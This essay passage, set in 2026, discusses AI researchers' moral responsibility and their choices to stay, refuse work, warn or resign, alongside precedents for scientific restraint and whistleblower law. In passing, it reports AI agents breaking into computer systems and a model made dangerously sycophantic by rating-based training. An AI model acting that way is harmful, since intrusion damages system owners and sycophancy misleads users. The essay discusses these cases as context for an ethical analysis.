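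| Case | Few actors | Weak commercial demand | Visible violations | Cheap substitutes | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing fission results, 1939 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Publishing fission results, 1940 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Gain-of-function virology, 2014–17 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly, where the government paid |
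| Soviet germ weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mirror life since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | So far |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Only for short pauses |

The two fission cases have the same entries but ended differently, so the four conditions can't fully explain the outcome. By 1940 the war had stopped European laboratories from publishing, and American physicists shared a fear of Germany. Breit could also ask for their cooperation from an official position, which Szilard had lacked. Agreement about the danger and confidence that others will comply seem to matter at least as much as the four conditions. The list also covers famous cases and omits experiments that scientists quietly decided not to do, so it may make restraint look rarer than it is.

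AI differs most from the successful cases in commercial demand. Mirror bacteria have no customers, whereas ChatGPT's revenue helps pay for its successors. The San Francisco team broke a rule when far less money was at stake. Leading in AI could also bring military and economic advantages that leading in mirror life would not.

The number of actors is somewhat more favorable to restraint in AI, because few companies can afford to compete. But Chinese developers are close behind, so an agreement among American companies would not last long without China. Without more advanced models, people could still use existing ones for much of what they now do with chatbots, but existing models cannot provide the cures and wealth that developers expect from superintelligence.

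Violations would be partly visible. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Franck and colleagues suggested rationing uranium ore, though they saw that rationing it tightly enough to prevent bombs would also prevent nuclear power. Governments could ration advanced chips in the same way, and inspectors could count them, but this would limit harmless uses of AI too unless inspectors could also see what the chips were being used for.

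These precedents refute the general claim that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, but they give much less reason to expect AI companies to hold back voluntarily for years. The companies' training pauses in 2026 resemble the 1974 moratorium, which was also brief and voluntary. A longer halt would need governments, inspectors and China's participation. AI has one advantage over fission in 1939, when the request to Joliot came from refugees with no official standing. Some of the people now asking governments for a way to slow AI down run the companies building it.

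## What one researcher is responsible for

Most people who build frontier AI cannot decide whether their company slows down. A researcher who thinks the work is too dangerous can only choose whether to do it, and may conclude that refusing is pointless because someone else would take the job.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this problem in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without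 scruples, who would probably push the research faster than George would.

A utilitarian judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, and would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself, so he must abandon a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better effects. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions behind his actions. George is distressed because he thinks the work is wrong. A utilitarian could count that distress among the bad effects of accepting, but this wouldn't tell George whether he is right about the work, which is what he wants to know.

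Williams thought that other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty people but will free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it. An AI researcher who could greatly lower the risk to everyone by taking a distasteful job would be closer to Jim's position than to George's.

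Most AI researchers differ from George in other ways too. His laboratory exists to develop weapons, whereas AI companies hope to cure diseases. He has almost no other way to support his family, while a skilled AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job. George also knows that his replacement would be keener on the work, which an AI researcher can rarely know. Williams acknowledges that examples like this arbitrarily leave out other courses of action, and an AI researcher's best option may be one of those.

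Integrity is also a poor guide for people whose deepest commitment is to the work itself. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) describes facing this problem. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and he wrote an online book about neural networks. He later began to fear that AI could destroy humanity, and considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist or taking the book offline. But he had devoted his life to science and saw it as a core part of who he was. Whether or not he turned against AI, he would have gone against something he cared about deeply, so he still had to work out whether the research was dangerous.

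### Who would take the job instead

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) measures a person's effect in a job by comparing it with what their replacement would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applies the same comparison to harm, arguing that an engineer can do more good by working for an oil company and giving most of the salary away than by refusing the job, if the replacement would have done at least as much damage. If the engineer would do more damage than the replacement, the good from the donations must far outweigh the extra harm. He excludes jobs such as contract killing from this argument.

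MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but thinks that many people's objections to a job rest on a mistake about its effects. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. He also cites Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German army. Schindler ran them inefficiently on purpose and used the money he made from them to save 1,200 Jews.

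These examples are less helpful to someone who does capabilities research. George would do less harm than his rival only because he would work with less enthusiasm. A talented AI researcher who works hard will probably speed up progress more than a replacement would, and one who deliberately works slowly is deceiving the employer and may soon lose the job. The researcher could still donate to safety research, but the donations would have to do enough good to outweigh the additional harm.

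Benjamin Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, points out that a worker's replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. Comparing the worker only with the first replacement is therefore also too simple. Suppose Ana would produce 10 units of AI progress a year at one company, while Ben produces 8 at another. If Ana refuses, Ben takes her job and produces 9, and a teacher who had not worked in AI takes Ben's old job and produces 7. Total progress falls from 18 to 16, so Ana's refusal makes a difference of two units, not the one unit we would get by comparing her only with Ben. If Ben's old job stays empty, the difference is nine units.

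Refusing therefore achieves more when skilled people are scarce. Carlini says researchers aren't interchangeable, which suggests that the best of them would be hard to replace. However, AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies. If these agents can do the work of people who leave, one person's refusal will slow research less than it used to.

### Small shares of a large harm

Even a researcher whom nobody would replace is one of thousands, and might think a single contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed this argument and "if I don't do it, someone else will" among several arguments that a single act is insignificant. He answered it with a story about bandits, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes in part. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's plate of beans. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every plate.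 Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, counts ignoring tiny effects on very many people among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Suppose 1,000 employees each make one small change to a chatbot, and each change keeps 100 million users awake for an extra 1.8 seconds a night. For each user, the changes together cost

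1,000 × 1.8 seconds = 30 minutes of sleep.

Across all users, one employee's change costs

100 million × 1.8 seconds = 50,000 hours of sleep a night.

Every employee can truthfully say that nobody noticed their change. Each has still done a thousandth of a serious harm.

Philosophers disagree about why this is wrong. One explanation is that 50,000 hours is a real loss however thinly it is spread. At first, Parfit thought we sometimes also need to consider what people do together. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither person makes a difference, but both act wrongly. In his draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he decided that we never need to consider joint effects. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible harms, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.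 Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that if many acts together make a noticeable difference, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference too. On that view, each employee has a small chance of being the one who leaves a user noticeably tired.

Some harms happen only when enough people contribute. Suppose 1,000 people work on a model, and a disaster will kill a million people if enough of them do so. Nobody knows how many are enough, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. One person who leaves then has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which is worth

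1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 expected lives.

Ignoring that chance because it is small would be another of the mistakes Parfit describes. He notes that if nuclear engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of disaster in each component, there would soon be a catastrophe, because there are many reactors and each has many components.

If everyone knows that 700 people are enough, one departure achieves nothing, because 301 people would have to leave to make a difference. Parfit says a person in this position should ask whether they could persuade the others to act with them. One refusal may also encourage more. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover, calls such effects spirals and says they can make a seemingly useless act useful. Joseph Rotblat could not start a spiral when he left the atomic bomb project, because security officers forbade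 him to explain why he was leaving.

An AI researcher is more likely to change when a powerful system arrives than whether it arrives. In an earlier illustration, bringing it forward by three months raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 21.1%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and 1,000 researchers contributed equally to the acceleration, each is responsible for

0.011 × 8 billion / 1,000 = 88,000 expected deaths.

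The benefits would arrive three months sooner too. If a safe superintelligence prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths a year, each researcher's share of the lives saved would be about

0.79 × 62 million × 0.25 / 1,000 ≈ 12,000.

On these assumptions, the work does far more harm than good. If the risk started at 2% instead of 20%, the figures would be about 9,000 deaths and 15,000 lives saved, so the work would do more good than harm, at least if only people now alive count.

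Being replaceable does not change whether a researcher's work does more expected harm than good. If someone else would have done nine tenths of the work, the expected deaths and the lives saved that are attributable to the researcher both shrink to a tenth. A researcher who says that others would have caused the harm anyway must accept that they would have found the cures too. The excuse works only if the replacement would have done the work more dangerously.

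### Many hands and complicity

These sums show how much a person's choice matters, but not how much blame the person deserves. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no one who caused it alone, intended it or knew enough to prevent it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a current example, in which an AI agent breaks into a computer system and responsibility is spread among the user, the company that made the model and the people who built the tool around it.

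The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, even if they make no difference. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, when a firestorm was already raging before many of the crews dropped their bombs. Each crew made almost no difference, but all of them took part in destroying the city. Kutz's view explains why sharing the work among more people does not make it innocent, but it does little to distinguish a model's chief designer from someone who runs the office payroll.

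In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that how much blame a person deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they contributed to it, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. Someone who shares the wrongdoers' purpose deserves more blame. A contribution counts for more if the wrong could not have happened without it and if nobody can undo it.

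The table applies five such factors to four people who contribute to a model that later causes a catastrophe. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | How central is the work? | Does the person know the danger? | Do they share the aim of building more powerful AI? | How easy are they to replace? | Can they undo the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | Very | Yes | Yes | Hard, if among the best | Rarely, once others have copied it |
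| Safety researcher | Very, if the company would not release the model without it | Yes | Often, if it can be safe | Often hard | Partly |
| Product engineer | Not very | Partly | Partly | Usually easy | Usually |
| Academic whose open paper the company used | It varies | Often not | Often not | Easy, if others were close to the same result | No |

Of the four, the model trainer bears the most responsibility for the risk of a catastrophe. None of them wants one, but the trainer knowingly helps to impose the risk, which is itself wrong if the argument from consent succeeds. The product engineer contributes less to that risk, although the revenue from a popular product pays for the next model. The product engineer could be more responsible than the trainer for harms to users. For example, an engineer who designs a feature to keep lonely people talking is closer to the resulting harm than the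 person who trained the model.

The academic usually deserves the least blame but can do the least to put things right, since nobody can withdraw a published idea. Security researchers have long disagreed about how to disclose software flaws. Some publish them openly to force companies to fix them, while others tell the company privately and publish later. Happe and colleagues say that if a tool helps attackers significantly more than defenders, its makers should withhold it. This is hard to judge in advance, because a tool that is fairly harmless when published can become dangerous through someone else's work. For example, existing hacking tools became much more successful when newer language models came out.

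### What a person could have foreseen

People generally deserve blame only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and they can foresee more as evidence accumulates. An engineer who added thumbs-up buttons to a chatbot in 2023 perhaps could not have predicted that training on those ratings would help make a model dangerously sycophantic. After OpenAI withdrew such a model in April 2025, anyone who trained on ratings without testing for sycophancy had much less excuse. Capabilities researchers at frontier companies can hardly say now that they have never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, since their own chief executives warn of it. They may sincerely believe the warnings are wrong, but they should have looked at the evidence carefully before deciding so, especially since their pay gives them a reason not to.

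The philosopher Luciano Floridi considers harms that nobody could have foreseen or intended, because they arise from many individually harmless acts. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), he proposes that everyone whose acts helped cause such a harm should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. The law already treats some makers of defective products similarly. He wants to give everyone involved a reason to prevent the next harm.

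This makes more sense as a theory of who should help fix the problem than as a theory of blame, because it would be unfair to blame the academic and the model trainer equally. Someone who accidentally starts a fire has a stronger duty to help put it out than a passer-by, even if the accident was not their fault.

### The case for moving to safety research

Carlini appeals to this kind of duty. After he spoke at a cryptography conference in 2025, a cryptographer asked him why cryptographers should work on AI safety when they hadn't caused the problem. Carlini didn't have a great answer. But he told the language-model researchers in Montreal, "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it." He wants capabilities researchers to switch to reducing harm from present or future models, and to choose problems that suit their skills. He now spends about half his time on dangers he would once have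 called science fiction.

Carlini also argues that safety needs more people than capabilities does. If things have gone very badly in five years, he thinks it will be because too few people thought about the risks, not because too few worked on making models better. His rough count of conference papers supports this. If 80 of every 100 researchers work on capabilities and 10 on safety, one who switches to safety shrinks the first group by about 1% but enlarges the second by 10%. The switch is worthwhile even if someone else takes the capabilities job, as long as the researcher is reasonably good at safety work and the work does good. Carlini compares staying in capabilities to spending the 1950s improving cigarettes, which could have been excellent science but would have left the world worse off.

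A safety researcher at a frontier developer can study the newest models and may persuade the company to delay a dangerous one. But the same work can help the company build faster. In 2017, researchers partly motivated by safety helped develop a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT. Nielsen worries about the power that even an obedient superintelligence would give its owner, and alignment research could make such a system more attractive to build.

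In Lepora and Goodin's account, someone can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to take part. They discuss aid workers who treated Rwandan refugees in Zaire in 1994, in camps controlled by people who had just carried out a genocide. The aid saved innocent lives but also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other sections stayed longer. A safety researcher can likewise justify staying if the work prevents more harm than it makes possible, but good intentions alone would not be enough.

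### Whether safety work can make a failure worse

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety research could do harm even if it prevents accidents for years. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her to fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

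1. An AI system will at some point fail disastrously.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.
5. We should therefore not do safety work.

One reply is that safety research might prevent a disaster altogether. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because fallible people must design and enforce every safeguard. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while a powerful system can do damage at random. Even if safeguards improved as fast as the dangers grew, the dangers would sometimes exceed what the safeguards could handle.

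Some invented figures show what the argument needs. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 10 million. If safety work has a chance s of preventing the later failure, the expected deaths with safety work are

(1 − s) × 10 million.

This is below 10,000 only if s exceeds 99.9%, which nobody could promise. But the comparison assumes that the early failure would be the last. Companies might carry on and cause the later one as well. If c is the chance that an early disaster leads people to prevent the later one, the expected deaths without safety work are

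10,000 + (1 − c) × 10 million.

Safety work is then the worse choice only if c is greater than s + 0.001, so a small disaster would have to be more likely to prevent a large one than safety research is.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They agree, but say AI may be different, because we can't be sure that the larger disasters will happen anyway, and a small disaster might prompt people to prevent them. They add that AI that seems safe attracts more money, which could bring the worst disaster sooner.

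The training pauses of 2026 suggest that companies learn something from small failures, but not enough to support the argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic resumed training within weeks. Nobody can guarantee that the next failure will be small. It would be reckless to let people die in the hope that their deaths would persuade companies to stop.

The argument by Cappelen and colleagues is most convincing against safety research that makes a more powerful model usable without making anyone more willing to stop. They do not object to ordinary measures that limit damage, such as medicines against a virus that an AI system might spread, unless those measures speed up AI development. Safety researchers can find out whether their work is of this kind by asking their employer, before a test begins, what result would delay the model's release. If no result would, the test may still reveal a flaw that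 the company can fix, but it will also help reassure people about a model the company had already decided to release.

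## Whether to stay, refuse, speak out or resign

In September 2026, four current or recent Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI might kill everyone. They made different choices about where to work. Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry. Joe Benton had just left the company's safety team to join METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams, endorsed much of what Coxon wrote but stayed at Anthropic.

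*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement by Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed no one else would act responsibly and so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). He thought American companies could agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

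He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would cut corners as the pressure grew. He had worked there for only four months. His statement is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believed, but weaker evidence of how the company would behave later.

### Staying to influence the company

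People who stay can study models that nobody outside has seen, and they can object before a release instead of after it. Their chance of making a difference need not be large. In an earlier illustration, 1,000 researchers together raised the risk of catastrophe by about 1.1 percentage points, or 0.0011 points each. Suppose one of them might someday persuade the company to take a precaution that lowers the risk by a full point. Staying breaks even if the chance of that is

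0.0011 / 1 = 0.11%,

or about one in 900. But the researcher should also compare staying with the best available alternative. Someone with a 0.3% chance of achieving as much at METR, where the work would not speed up AI, should go there even if the chance at Anthropic is also 0.3%.

Staff who try to influence AI companies from inside have a mixed record, and most of it is hidden from outsiders. Anthropic's staff may have helped bring about its training pause in August, but outsiders cannot tell. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Nolan reports that Marks wrote, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is encouraging because senior people have the most influence, but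 it also shows that their concern has not been enough to stop the work.

A seat on a board carries more formal power than a job on a safety team. In September OpenAI announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would join the board of its nonprofit foundation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Most employees will never get such an offer. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has long advised people to judge jobs at AI companies case by case, and to be most wary of roles that mainly make models more capable.

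### Refusing particular work

An employee can also stay but refuse some tasks, such as training a model to do AI research by itself. This delays the work if few people can do it, and it forces a manager to defend the project. Refusing achieves little if a colleague or an AI agent can take over the next day. An employee gives up less by refusing than by resigning, but most American employers can legally dismiss someone for refusing a task unless the task is illegal.

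In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to help identify objects in drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Nine engineers separately refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

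The campaign changed what Google did, but other contractors continued working on Maven, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The Maven contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, whereas a frontier model is an AI company's main product. When Google employees held sit-ins in 2024 against a larger cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, the company kept the contract and fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count.

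The number of employees who act together matters most. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Almost no company could survive losing nearly all its staff at once. However, OpenAI's employees were defending a chief executive they liked and a planned sale of their shares, whereas a strike for safety would mean giving up money.

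In the online discussion *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one writer urges AI researchers to form a union and strike until their employers move capabilities staff to alignment work. Another replies that strikers would lose their jobs if they acted now, but might achieve something in a year or two. A third worries that a union would put salaries ahead of preventing extinction. The July letter on pacing AI shows that many researchers can act together when they risk little.

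### Warning people inside and outside

A warning works by giving information to somebody who can act on it. An employee who warns a manager keeps the company's secrets but relies on the company to respond. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding. Some of them then speak out, and the company eliminates their team in a reorganisation.

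OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has made giving warnings look riskier. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

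The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers also wrote that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

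OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot say who is right. Companies do have legitimate secrets, since a detailed account of how an agent broke into a computer system, for example, could help someone repeat the attack. But whoever is right, other employees know that people whose work involved talking to outsiders lost their jobs over how they did it, and they may not know where the limit is. A cautious employee will tell an evaluator less. This weakens the promise that Altman and Dario Amodei made in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, because evaluators learn a great deal from candid staff. Written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would help.

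Opinions seem safer to share than information. Hubinger and Marks gave their views of the danger without revealing how any model works, and Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Opinions are also easier to ignore. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving and nothing a regulator could investigate. CNN (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he was not its head of safety.

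### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers from AI. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee is protected when reporting that a company has broken the law, for instance by making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. When a danger breaks no law, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents are protected for reporting it. Such a danger must also pose a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York protects people who report significant harm to even one person.

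The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law, which FindLaw reproduces, lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists, readers of X or private evaluators such as METR. On its face, the section would therefore have given little protection to Korbak's conversations with METR or Coxon's public statement.

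Employees who do use a listed route have an advantage in court, because they need only show that their report more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

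California's penalties for retaliating against AI whistleblowers are weak. LawAI puts the state's fine at up to $10,000 per violation, for companies with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages. Legislators removed contractors from the protections at a late stage, according to a California State Assembly analysis, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. The law also covers only companies that have used a very large amount of computing power to train a model. In January, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

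Federal law protects private-sector employees mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, because Anthropic is now publicly traded, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects its staff if they report that the company has deceived its shareholders. That could cover reports of a false claim about safety, but not reports of a danger the company has honestly disclosed.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest proposal. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the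 annual defence bill, with protection extended to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version.

Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Employees could then take a concern to a federal official in the same building, which would be much less daunting than writing to an attorney general. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

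### Contracts and shares

Legal protection is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to speak out. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although refusing put his vested shares, worth nearly $2 million, at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the case. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

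Shares can influence people without any such agreement. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and the price rose 17% on the first day, as the Associated Press reported. Suppose a researcher owns 20,000 shares outright and will receive another 20,000 by staying for four more years. At the offer price, each block is worth

20,000 × $83 = $1.66 million.

The researcher has a financial reason to stay, because resigning today would forfeit the second block. The researcher also has a financial reason to keep quiet, because a public warning that lowered the share price by 5% would reduce the value of the first block by $83,000.

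Going public also makes the second problem easier to solve. Employees of a private company can rarely sell their shares when they want to, but employees of a public company usually can after an initial waiting period. A safety researcher who sells shares as soon as they receive them has less reason to worry about the share price, though it still affects the value of shares they have yet to earn.

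Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so criticising that company could cost him money. Both facts make his warning more credible. He also seems unusual, since most people who resign over safety have presumably worked long enough to keep their shares.

Resigning is riskier for some employees than for others. A foreign researcher who resigns while on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, normally has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. Anyone considering a job at an AI company would do well to read its confidentiality and exit terms before accepting, and to save enough to live on for a year. Those who think they may need to disclose a document should see a lawyer first.

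### Leaving

Resigning takes away some of the company's labour, can draw attention to the danger, and frees the person to do something else. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, argued for resigning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

Yoshua Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it conflicts with the pressure to ship the next model. He thinks no company or country is ready to safely build AI that could cause a catastrophe, and he does not expect adequate regulation in time. He rejects each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He also says people can do better work outside them. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design,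 and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it when he made this argument.

Bengio has an interest in recruiting for LawZero, though he is open about it. His letter is most persuasive when he describes his own mistakes. For years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He thinks people at the companies may be doing the same, and quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and put their heads down.

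The best reply is that departures leave less cautious people in charge. Benton feels the force of this even though he left. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues who feel they must either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Some invented figures show how much could be lost. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to help release a model that had failed a safety test, and it would take 250 to stop the release. If 100 of the 300 resign and only 20 of their replacements would refuse, the number falls to

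300 − 100 + 20 = 220,

and the company can release the model.

OpenAI's history gives the reply some support. Many of its safety researchers left in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) he suspected that they, like him, thought the company was fairly close to building AI as generally capable as humans and was not ready for it. After OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, a former senior employee told Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Two years later, executives were reportedly overruling warnings about testing. The departures may have contributed to this, or the people who left may have been right that nobody would listen to them.

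Bengio can answer that 300 cautious people are useless if they never refuse anything. So the reply justifies staying only for those who would act when it mattered and who have some say in what the company does. It does little to justify staying for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, and much more for someone like Hubinger. Bengio's appeal to people who "prioritize safety" is therefore aimed at many of those whose departure would do the most harm, and he concedes that their access to information and resources is a reason to stay.

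Benton's choice avoids part of the dilemma because he takes his knowledge of Anthropic's safety work to METR and no longer helps the company compete. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible. But METR can inspect only what the companies agree to show it.

### Whether resignations change anything

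Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would match him. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised external auditors, according to Lau and colleagues.

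Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this, because the July letter and repeated break-ins by AI agents were also pushing the companies to slow down. His clearest effect was on public attention, since his post had more than 115 million views within days. Senator Schiff (2026) responded to that week's warnings in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* and later introduced one of the main AI bills. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups cited whistleblowers' accounts in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards. Republican senators still blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

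Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth prominent departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. The earlier ones attracted less attention. One difference was that Hubinger publicly backed Coxon while still leading alignment research at Anthropic, which made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled junior employee. Neither man would have had the same effect alone, so anyone considering resigning should first find out which senior colleagues would confirm the warning.

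### Facts that should change the decision

People get used to their jobs, and each disappointment can seem too small to resign over, so it helps to decide in advance what would be enough. The table lists some facts an employee could observe, with a suggested response to each.

| What the employee observes | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The company delays a release because of a safety team's findings | Stay, if the work itself is defensible |
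| A manager cannot name any test result that would delay the next model | Refuse to work on tests that mainly reassure the public |
| The company breaks a safety commitment, or weakens it shortly before it would apply | Object in writing and set a date for an answer; if the company has broken the law, report it to the attorney general |
| The company blocks publication of evidence of danger and cannot identify a legitimate secret in it | Take the evidence to a regulator by a protected route, or move somewhere that allows publication |
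| The company punishes a colleague for using an approved channel | Stop relying on that channel and get legal advice before saying more |
| Managers have rejected several serious warnings, and the employee's own work makes models more capable | Leave |
| An outside evaluator or regulator offers a job with real access to the companies' models | Leave, unless the employee has unusual influence where they are |

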